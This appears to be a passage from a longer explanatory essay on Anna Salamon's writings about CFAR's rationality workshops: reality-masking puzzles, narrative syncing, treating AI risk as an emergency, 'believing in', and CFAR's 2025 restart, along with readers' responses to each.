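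Salamon's other examples came from CFAR's own workshops. Participants arrived feeling that certain people, organizations or ideas were "yucky". CFAR taught them to question these reactions, and afterwards they were more likely to override them. Overriding distaste lets people look fairly at arguments or groups they would have rejected on sight, but distaste also protects them from things that are bad in ways they can't yet explain. A commenter called rosehadshar described accepting effective altruism's conclusions after a partner argued for them, and then spending a long time on a job and volunteer work they disliked. It hadn't occurred to rosehadshar that they could say they were still unhappy with the argument, didn't know why, and would not change their mind yet. CFAR wasn't involved in this case, but a workshop on questioning distaste might make people less able to hold out against an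 argument in this way.

James Payor, another commenter, thought an instructor should treat the reaction as evidence about how the person thinks and what keeps them steady. In his view, trying to get around it without finding out what caused it would itself be reality-masking. CFAR later gave similar advice in the letter that opens Sabien's *Participant Handbook* (2021). The letter tells people who have not attended a workshop to skip anything that seems like a bad idea and to notice if a technique feels "off" by their existing standards.

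Another defense was having several goals and not ranking them. Participants would say they also liked doing something, even though they knew it wasn't rational. CFAR warned them against the "straw Vulcan", a caricature of rational people as having no use for feelings. But it also encouraged them to make their goals more consistent, which can stop people from working against themselves. Salamon saw that this sometimes removed whatever had kept them from deciding that nearly everything they valued was only a means to one supreme goal. A person with many goals can be badly wrong about one and still have others to live for. Goal factoring may make the problem worse, because it has people identify what each activity is for, and someone preoccupied with AI can always answer that an evening with friends is for avoiding burnout.

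The last defense was acting from a social role. In the goal-factoring class, CFAR used to discourage people from giving "I'm a college student" as their reason for preparing for an exam, and asked them to name the result they wanted from studying. This helps a student who is working hard toward a degree they have no use for. But roles are also useful, because they let people meet their obligations without working out the reasons again every morning. A student who no longer accepts "I'm a college student" as a reason to study, and who can't think of a good enough result that evening, may not study.

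Salamon wrote that these changes were not all bad, but that their harm was easy to underestimate. A commenter, Jiro, went further, arguing that people need the immune system because their reasoning is faulty, so they can't safely switch it off whenever it blocks an accurate belief. That would be like letting the police search a house without a warrant as long as the owner is guilty. Everyone thinks their own beliefs are accurate, so in practice the exception would always apply. Salamon had not proposed such a rule, and she wanted a way of teaching that disabled less. But the objection does apply to the well-meaning instructor she described, who is already convinced that AI risk is real and sees a participant's resistance as an obstacle.

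Salamon guessed that the amount of masking at CFAR had been "strategically significant" but not "utterly overwhelming", though she gave no numbers. In the comments on *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, she added that psychologically dubious habits had been building up among Berkeley's rationalists for five years or more, and that workshops had accidentally become a "gateway drug" to them. Participants saw happy, healthy-looking people experimenting on their own minds, became less wary of doing it themselves, and had just enough practice to try riskier methods elsewhere.

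### Is the masking in the puzzle or in the person?

Ben Pace, who had pressed CFAR for checkable evidence in the AMA, could not work out which problems were supposed to be the masking ones. He thought it was good to learn not to reject ideas merely for sounding absurd, and he could imagine healthy and unhealthy ways of doing that. He had also tutored math, without falling into Salamon's trap. Nobody was paying him, his mother had told him to do it, and he mostly drew diagrams and had fun. At 14, he had spent about five minutes on each question in a physics puzzle book before reading the answer, and had learned nothing. Now he spent two or three hours on each. Since the book was the same, any difference in what he learned had to come from how he used it.

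Salamon replied that what counts as a "puzzle" depends on the person. She meant any situation that gets someone to tinker, trying things and adjusting to the results. A rubber toy with peanut butter inside is a puzzle for some dogs but not for most people. This largely concedes Pace's point. Tutoring is not a masking puzzle in itself, but it can become one for a tutor who badly needs to feel that the lesson went well.

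The concession makes the idea more useful because it gives a teacher something to change. Salamon liked that Pace had not cared much about results. A commenter, cousin_it, had similarly noticed that doing things because they are important seems to invite self-deception, while doing them because they are interesting mostly turns out well. If that is right, masking is hard to avoid at a workshop whose staff believe the future of humanity may depend on it.

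Salamon then tried to restate the distinction in terms of what is learning to predict or manipulate what. When the child whittles, a process in her core self is learning to predict and manipulate the wood, and this reveals reality. When a process outside the core self learns to control what information reaches the core self, this often masks reality, though both kinds of learning can happen at once.

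Salamon meant this to extend the distinction between reasoning and rationalization. Someone who reasons goes from the evidence to a conclusion, while someone who rationalizes starts with the conclusion and looks for evidence to support it. Rationalization usually happens in one person's head, but masking can involve several people. The tutor, for example, learned to influence her students, and they misled her about how well she had taught. Salamon wanted an account of such group processes as clear as the existing account of rationalization. She said she didn't have one and was "not all that satisfied" with her two categories, but she found them more useful than what she had before.

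She also found a case that the restatement could not settle. Suppose a person's explicit reasoning starts reaching very strange conclusions, and a gut feeling that something is wrong makes them stop taking the argument seriously. Both the reasoning and the feeling are part of the core self. If an instructor helps them overrule the feeling, the act is both revealing and masking, because it gives the reasoning access to more of the world and the feeling access to less.

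This is a serious gap, because people resisting an argument about AI at a workshop are often in this position. CFAR even had a technique for such conflicts, Internal Double Crux, in which people let two disagreeing parts of themselves argue. CFAR stopped teaching it at mainline workshops shortly before pausing those workshops in 2020. *More details on CFAR's new workshops* (2025) gives a reason for leaving it out of the revived program: it often seemed to harm people's sense of being whole and in charge of their own lives. The revived program still teaches the inner simulator, double crux and goal factoring.

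### What readers made of the essay

Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific LessWrong writer, welcomed the essay but thought Salamon might have her comparison with religion backwards. It would be odd, he argued, to stop believing in God and conclude that one may no longer buy hot cocoa. This conclusion would make much more sense for a new convert, who has found something so important that everything else looks like a waste. Pace replied that his own experience had felt more like losing a faith, because he had stopped trusting civilization to keep things all right. The same person can have both experiences, but they call for different help. Someone who has lost the reasons for an old value needs new ones, while a convert may still have the reasons and need to stop one cause from overriding them. Mowshowitz's version fits the participants who gave up having several goals.

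Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, had gone through most of the disruptions that Salamon described and doubted that a weakened immune system was enough to explain them. His own were tied to much older feelings of guilt and worthlessness. He had reasoned the same way, that he had no right to rest, when depressed friends leaned on him for help. Rejecting extreme forms of the view that only consequences matter helped, but he recovered more fully only after he dealt with the feelings. He suspected that people with such feelings are especially drawn to a system of correct rules because they hope that following the rules well enough will end the guilt. If so, the people a workshop is most likely to harm are also unusually likely to sign up.

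Sotala suggested replacing Salamon's two categories with two separate questions, whether something helps people see the world more clearly and whether it helps them get more of what they want. The answers can differ. Learning about AI risk, for example, may help someone see the world more clearly while making their hopes look less likely to come true. If they then throw themselves into the cause, they can stop noticing how little they are getting of what they want. They are then doing worse on both questions while believing they are doing well on both. Sotala thought there was no general way for people to tell which of these was happening to them.

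A commenter called interstice applied the idea to beliefs about AI risk. People who work on safety outside the main AI field have an emotional reason to think the field won't solve the problem without them, because that would make their work more important. People inside the field have an emotional reason to think it will. Someone who becomes convinced of the danger has therefore not necessarily started to see more clearly, though these motives don't determine who is right.

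The essay was popular. LessWrong users later voted on the best posts of 2020. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022) reports that people nominated 400 posts and 211 users took part. *Book Launch* (2023) lists Salamon's essay among the 43 in the printed collection that followed. Mowshowitz supported including it, but wrote that its title advertised "a shorter and better post that does not fully exist". He wanted her to write that post, which would discuss puzzles in general and leave out CFAR and AI.

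*2020 Review Article* (2022), a summary written during the vote, describes masking puzzles as about controlling oneself and others, and revealing puzzles as about understanding parts of reality that are not agents. This is simpler than Salamon's distinction but misses its point. One of her examples of a revealing puzzle is a driver who notices how pedestrians dart into the street. The driver learns something true about pedestrians, even though they are agents.

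### How to tell helpful loosening from harm

The math tutor could have found out what was happening by giving a student an unfamiliar problem and asking someone else to mark the answer. CFAR could have tested the immune system similarly. Before a workshop, participants would read 40 strange claims from medicine, history and other subjects, half known to be true and half known to be false, and say which they believed. Some months later they would judge a similar set, and so would a comparison group that had not yet attended.

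Suppose that participants at first accept 4 of the 20 true claims and 2 of the 20 false ones. If they later accept 12 true and 3 false, they have become more open to strange ideas and still reject most of the false ones. If they accept 12 true and 10 false, they have mainly become less skeptical, and only about 55% of what they accept is true, down from 67%. Both groups could say that the workshop had helped them take surprising truths seriously, so their testimonials would not reveal the difference. The test could show whether the training had made people easier to fool, but not whether their beliefs about advanced AI were correct.

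Goals and roles need a different check, such as asking friends or colleagues from outside the community, before the workshop and a year later, whether the person keeps promises, has interests that serve no larger mission, and can turn down a request from someone they admire. The last question matters because, as Salamon warned in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), people who get used to deferring to instructors about strange things to do with their minds may later defer to someone running a cult. Outside observers are important because a person who has lost a warning sign may not notice that it is gone. If Sotala is right about who is vulnerable, CFAR would also have to look at the people who did worst, since an average gain like the ones in its 2015 survey could hide serious harm to a few.

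Salamon guessed that workshops were good for people who came from a stable life and went back to it, and more doubtful for those who lived in the Bay Area without a job, family or other anchor and were searching for meaning. The second group might have done badly anyway, so CFAR could have checked her guess by comparing people in similar circumstances who did and didn't attend.

When CFAR announced new workshops in September 2025, Salamon was still asking readers what data to collect. She wanted participants to have more contact with things that would show whether their new ways of thinking worked. Her model was Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert where people experiment with drugs and their identities but may also have to repair an electronic sculpture without spare parts after a windstorm.

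## How group talk passes for information, and Salamon's later account of CFAR's errors

In her essay on masking puzzles, Salamon wanted a better account of how groups, as well as individuals, stop noticing things. Her later essay *Narrative Syncing* gives part of that account by describing sentences that sound like reports but mainly serve to get people thinking or talking the same way.

A child who starts a game by announcing "The sand is lava" is proposing a rule rather than describing the beach, and the rule holds because the other children play along. Similarly, when someone starting a series of talks announces "Colloquium is at 3pm on Wednesdays," people will come at three because they heard the announcement. Someone who says "We don't shout around here" usually means that the listener should stop shouting, though the sentence has the form of an observation about local habits.

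Salamon contrasted these with "It will probably rain tomorrow", which nobody can make true by saying it. A visitor could also report, without taking a side, that people in a certain office avoid shouting and shun those who do it. That would be information, even though it is worded much like the house rule.

Some readers replied that philosophers already called this a "performative utterance", meaning speech that brings about what it describes. Salamon's category is a little wider because it also includes announcing the colloquium's time again after it has been fixed, which doesn't create the agreement to meet then but can strengthen it.

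### A newcomer asks for career advice

Salamon's main example comes from AIRCS, the workshops for possible alignment researchers. "Alec", a composite of several participants, asks her which career he should choose to help with AI risk.

In one version she admits to Alec that she isn't sure. She names some groups that are hiring, but says that no ready-made career is reasonably guaranteed to help, and encourages him to develop his own view of the problem. Alec is frustrated and asks why he even signed up. In another version she tells him to study machine learning or computer engineering and apply to AI safety organizations. He accepts this, and she feels vaguely "dirty" without knowing why.

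She later concluded that Alec had been asking which careers would make her, MIRI and their community regard him as a real member. In her first answer, she declined to judge this but didn't tell him she was declining. This was especially confusing because elsewhere at the workshop she did act as someone who helped decide who belonged and which ideas were legitimate. Her second answer sounded like the judgment he wanted, and he could take it as a promise she hadn't meant to make, that the group would accept him and share responsibility for his choice.

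Alec could then spend years on machine learning believing that an expert had judged it useful, when he had really learned what the people around him approved of. Salamon also worried that once a career recommendation becomes the group's position, others in the room who think machine learning research makes AI more dangerous may keep quiet, and people may become more careful about what they say on other subjects too.

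In a third version, Salamon tells Alec that the group tries not to have an approved answer. She offers to share her own views, warns him that others disagree, and says she would help him look for funding if he found a promising idea. She is still setting a group norm, but Alec can see her doing it.

One reader found Salamon's interpretation of Alec uncharitable. The reader had once asked a cooking teacher how much salt to add, and the teacher's answer, "I don't know", sounded like a refusal to help. A more useful answer would have been that nobody can give a fixed amount, and that cooks add a little, taste and adjust. Alec may likewise have disliked the first answer because it taught him so little. Salamon accepted that the example was not persuasive on its own and that different people in Alec's position could want different things.

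Even if she was right about Alec, his question about what counted was sensible. In the comments on CFAR's 2025 announcement of new workshops, someone who had worked on AIRCS called it part of an extended job interview for MIRI. Staff had deep personal conversations with participants and then decided in meetings who had made the cut.

### Testing for pressure

In a comment on the essay, Salamon proposed testing for narrative syncing by asking whether there is pressure not to disagree with a statement, and whether that pressure comes from a need to protect the group's game, coordination or apparent consensus. A child who says that the sand doesn't look like lava is spoiling the game. An employee who doubts that a start-up will succeed may get a similar reaction, because colleagues use the plan to coordinate their work. Some chief executives had told Salamon that they felt pressure to state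 confident beliefs to support this coordination, and that they found it difficult.

Another commenter thought that people seldom confuse the two kinds of speech and that it rarely matters when they do. Someone who asks the members of a go club how to improve will get the same advice whether they want to win or to fit in. Following it will make them play better and become more like the other members.

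Salamon agreed about most go clubs, but thought they were unusual. Members regularly win and lose games, which exposes bad advice, and they play alone, so they don't need to agree on a plan. She expected more trouble in churches, campaigning organizations and companies built around one person's vision. AI safety also lacks these protections, since nobody finds out quickly whether a career has reduced the risk, and many people are trying to work together.

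The exchange led her to narrow her complaint to what worried her most, sentences that discourage dissent and that people also take for information. Her example was calling the September 11 attackers cowards, when the speaker's purpose is to establish how everyone must talk about them. Someone may also discourage dissent after a long argument about dinner by saying irritably that a restaurant is great and everyone has agreed to go, but nobody takes that as an assessment of the restaurant.

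It remained unclear what counts as narrative syncing. Salamon thought that people who say "gross" when someone admits to liking pineapple on pizza are probably not doing it, because they aren't protecting a shared plan. A commenter disagreed, and Salamon asked why, and whether they at least agreed that the pressure wasn't about keeping a game going. The commenter answered that such people are still conveying what the group finds acceptable, and that people often enforce conformity out of habit, copying others who may once have had a reason. Salamon's test is hard to apply in those cases, because nobody may know where the pressure comes from.

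The first half of the test is easier to use. Someone can say "I'm not sure that's true" and see whether the others give reasons or become annoyed. But annoyance is weak evidence, because experts also lose patience with beginners who are wrong. Salamon recommended that when a newcomer questions an assumption in the middle of a long discussion, the group ask them to accept it for the sake of argument. The group can then continue without pretending the question is settled.

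### What shaped CFAR's classes

Salamon changed her mind about CFAR in 2020. She had come to think that both CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI put too much effort into getting large numbers of people to share a position. *Narrative Syncing* was one attempt to explain this. Another was *Comment reply*, a long answer to a LessWrong reader that she posted on June 9, 2022 and labeled as guesswork. (She was not satisfied with either.)

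In the reply, Salamon asked why CFAR had not made more progress on an art of rationality that helps people with hard problems such as AI risk. She wrote that staff had kept or dropped classes based on whether the staff found them convincing, whether students liked them, and whether staff approved of how students changed. They had paid too little attention to whether a class helped anyone solve a problem outside the workshop. Checking this is slow and often disappointing, so an instructor who skips it can produce more classes, and more popular ones.

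Salamon had hoped that caring about AI would keep CFAR honest, because a technique that didn't work wouldn't help against a real danger. But it took too long to find out whether a technique had helped with AI safety. She could tell much sooner whether participants were considering careers in the field, were impressed by the staff, or seemed likely to defer to MIRI, and she came to favor techniques that had these effects.

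Internal Double Crux, a technique for arguing with oneself, shows how this happened. Salamon based it partly on how mathematicians read a proof, questioning themselves until a result they have accepted also feels obvious. She meant it to improve people's reasoning, and led many participants through a 90-minute version about AI risk. But it became prominent in the AI workshops largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously. She once used it with a man she calls Bob, who had burned out working on AI safety. He stopped worrying about burnout, went back to the work, and burned out badly again about a year later. From this and similar cases, she concluded that the technique often helped people talk themselves into things they already had a motive to believe.

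She also described trying to make AIRCS impressive. MIRI kept some of its research private, so she reasoned that participants needed another way to judge its ability and could go by how well the staff thought. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks and often kept quiet about her own views when they might look foolish or differed from MIRI's. This undermined the evidence she was trying to provide, because participants were judging staff who had hidden their confusion.

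Salamon proposed tying the training to outside work with results that are hard to fake, such as programming, woodworking or research that improves someone's understanding. CFAR had done this occasionally. Focusing, a technique for putting vague feelings into words, came to be respected there partly because it had helped with research. In 2022 she was also trying out small workshops designed to keep people's attention on the world rather than on acquiring prescribed mental habits.

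Some readers thought Salamon was too hard on CFAR. One wrote that CFAR had got quite far, and wondered how much of the trouble came from the Bay Area, which is good at producing persuasive ideas and raising money for them. Another said the workshops had permanently increased their sense of agency, and suggested that some benefits might take ten years to appear. Salamon agreed that CFAR had done real good, and listed friendships, useful techniques and more people reading the Sequences. Most of these benefits are compatible with her diagnosis, because a workshop can change lives without making much progress on how to reason about AI.

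### Treating AI as an emergency

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, published five weeks later, Salamon (2022) described a related error. People were giving up hobbies, friendships and plans for children because they saw AI as an emergency. She thought this made sense only if the emergency was short and they knew what to do about it. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to finish a task, but not someone who has a year. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may reasonably take a mind-numbing job with long hours, because they know exactly how the money will help.

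She thought the period of greatest danger from AI could be a couple of years away or more than thirty, and nobody understood well how to make AI safe. She therefore wanted people to build abilities useful in many situations, such as scientific knowledge, honesty and experience of finishing projects with others. Her argument depended more on this poor understanding than on the timing, so it applies less to someone who has a good plan. She granted that some people who were overworking had better plans than most, but she had doubts even about them.

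In the comments, Salamon suggested that alarming messages spread partly because they tell people to drop everything and pass them on. She also described how, around 2016, she had wanted a child but decided to wait because of AI. Friends thought her reasoning was sound, and she believed she had made peace with the decision. Over time she became depressed and found it hard to care about anything, which she connected with giving up something she wanted so deeply.

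Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong user, loved the essay but thought it still treated AI and daily life too much as separate worlds, since a parent who saves for a child's college also has a reason to reduce the chance that AI kills the child first. He thought many people needed nearly the opposite advice, that they could ask more of themselves without falling apart. Salamon agreed that there is only one world. But she suspected that many people think they ought to believe in particular safety efforts without really expecting them to help, and that sacrifices made for that reason are especially likely to go wrong.

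### Believing in something

*Narrative Syncing* left open what to do about statements that help make themselves true. In *Believing In*, Salamon (2024) returned to the problem by describing a mistake from an early CFAR test session. She asked volunteers to write down something they believed, expecting predictions the group could check. They wrote "the environment", "kindness" and "respecting people". At the time she concluded that people were so bad at reasoning that they didn't know what a belief was.

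She now thought that they had been doing something sensible. Making a prediction is like betting on an outcome that the bet doesn't affect, while believing in something is like backing a crowdfunding campaign, where each contribution makes success more likely. A preference for sunshine should not affect a weather forecast, but people can reasonably prefer good projects when deciding what to back. They can also believe in a project and make predictions about it at the same time. The founder of a bakery can put her savings into it, plan every day around its success, and still tell an investor that it has a 30% chance of lasting five years.

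*Believing In* distinguishes this from deception by whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see how the speaker came to make it. The baker's commitment is not deceptive because she can explain all of it and still attract staff. A founder who privately expects failure but promises success would lose investors if they could see his reasoning.

Salamon wrote in a comment that her older concept had described such talk from the outside and missed the sincere commitment often behind it. She still wanted a term for cases where people no longer have that commitment and use the words to manipulate others. Some readers doubted her account of what people ordinarily mean. One said that "I believe in you" meant "I expect you to succeed", with no offer of support. That may be right about the phrase, but forecasting and committing are still different.

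### The restart

CFAR announced new workshops on September 25, 2025, after what it called about five years of hibernation, though it had run four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. According to CFAR's *november 2025 workshop pilot program*, the November 2025 workshop was its first mainline workshop since 2022. CFAR also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, so that it wouldn't seem to be the only official center for the subject. Readers complained that this was awkward in conversation, and Salamon soon made the request optional.

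In *What's going on at CFAR?*, published that December, she described the old workshops as doing something "to" their guests. She had been constantly frightened about AI, and had given most attention to people who might work on AI safety, donate or spread CFAR's culture. She had also tried to present CFAR as run in the best or most rational way. When someone criticized it publicly, she felt she had to change course, refute them, or prevent such criticism in future, for instance by withholding information. She feared even a few vocal critics would destroy staff morale. This resembles her start-up example, because CFAR's staff depended on a belief that outsiders were not supposed to disturb.

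Several practices changed as a result. CFAR no longer designs its workshops to recruit for AI safety or tells guests that attending will help with AI risk. Instructors work very part-time for hourly pay, so that their income and sense of purpose depend less on CFAR's survival. Guests are supposed to use their own judgment when trying techniques. About a third of the material is new. On the last day of the November workshop, guests spent three and a half hours taking turns as a "hero", who worked on whatever they liked, and a "sidekick", who helped as the hero directed. Salamon also published principles that she planned to review every three months, including a rule against imposing large burdens on people for distant benefits they can't check.

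She believed the November workshop had solved the problem of power over guests. As evidence, she reported that she had felt relaxed, that a fellow instructor had liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling at war with them, and that the hero exercise had scored best in the exit survey. These are encouraging signs about the atmosphere, but they show what staff and students enjoyed, which is the kind of evidence that *Comment reply* had blamed for leading CFAR astray.

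Former staff disagreed about the restart. Adam Scholl and Lauren Lee, both former instructors, welcomed it. Sabien, who had been curriculum director, said he would strongly discourage friends and family from going, because he did not trust some of the team to take proper care of participants. He thought more than 95% of past participants had had no such problem, and said he could not be more specific. Salamon rejected the charge, saying that staff had felt a duty of care throughout and that she had generally told participants about her aims, such as recruiting for AI safety, when they were relevant. She acknowledged a different mistake, concerning narrative syncing and how she had set up the community.

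Tsvi, a LessWrong user who had found earlier CFAR programs helpful, took a position between these. He thought that CFAR had often damaged people's thinking because it did not treat newcomers as authors of the group's story, and that its repeated fixes had not addressed the cause. Salamon agreed that the problem was hard to fix and said this was the main reason the restart had taken five years.

She also reported that about 1,800 people had attended events of at least four and a half days, and that she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during or shortly after a workshop. She knew of one more among people who had committed to a workshop but not yet attended. She did not say how many people were in that second group or how long they had waited, so the figures can't show whether workshops raise the risk. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come,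 or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first.

The alumni community, which had its reunion barricaded by protesters in November 2019, had become less active and less trusting over the years. Salamon thought this was partly because time had passed and partly because CFAR hadn't run a community very well. She proposed a new community in which membership would lapse after a year or two unless people contributed. She also warned alumni not to assume that CFAR had carefully vetted everyone they met through the organization.

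Under the new approach, CFAR also gave up its old reasons for asking for money. Most donations before 2020 had come from people worried about AI, and many effective altruists had paid for workshops because they expected to become better at doing good. At the end of 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for roughly four months. It had lost about $28,400 on the November workshop and expected to lose about $130,600 on four more in 2026. Salamon said that if CFAR could not support itself under the new approach, she would close it rather than return to the old one.

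The first of the four took place near Austin, Texas, in January. In June, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Kingsley and pregreene, announced another in the San Francisco Bay Area from September 30 to October 4, 2026.
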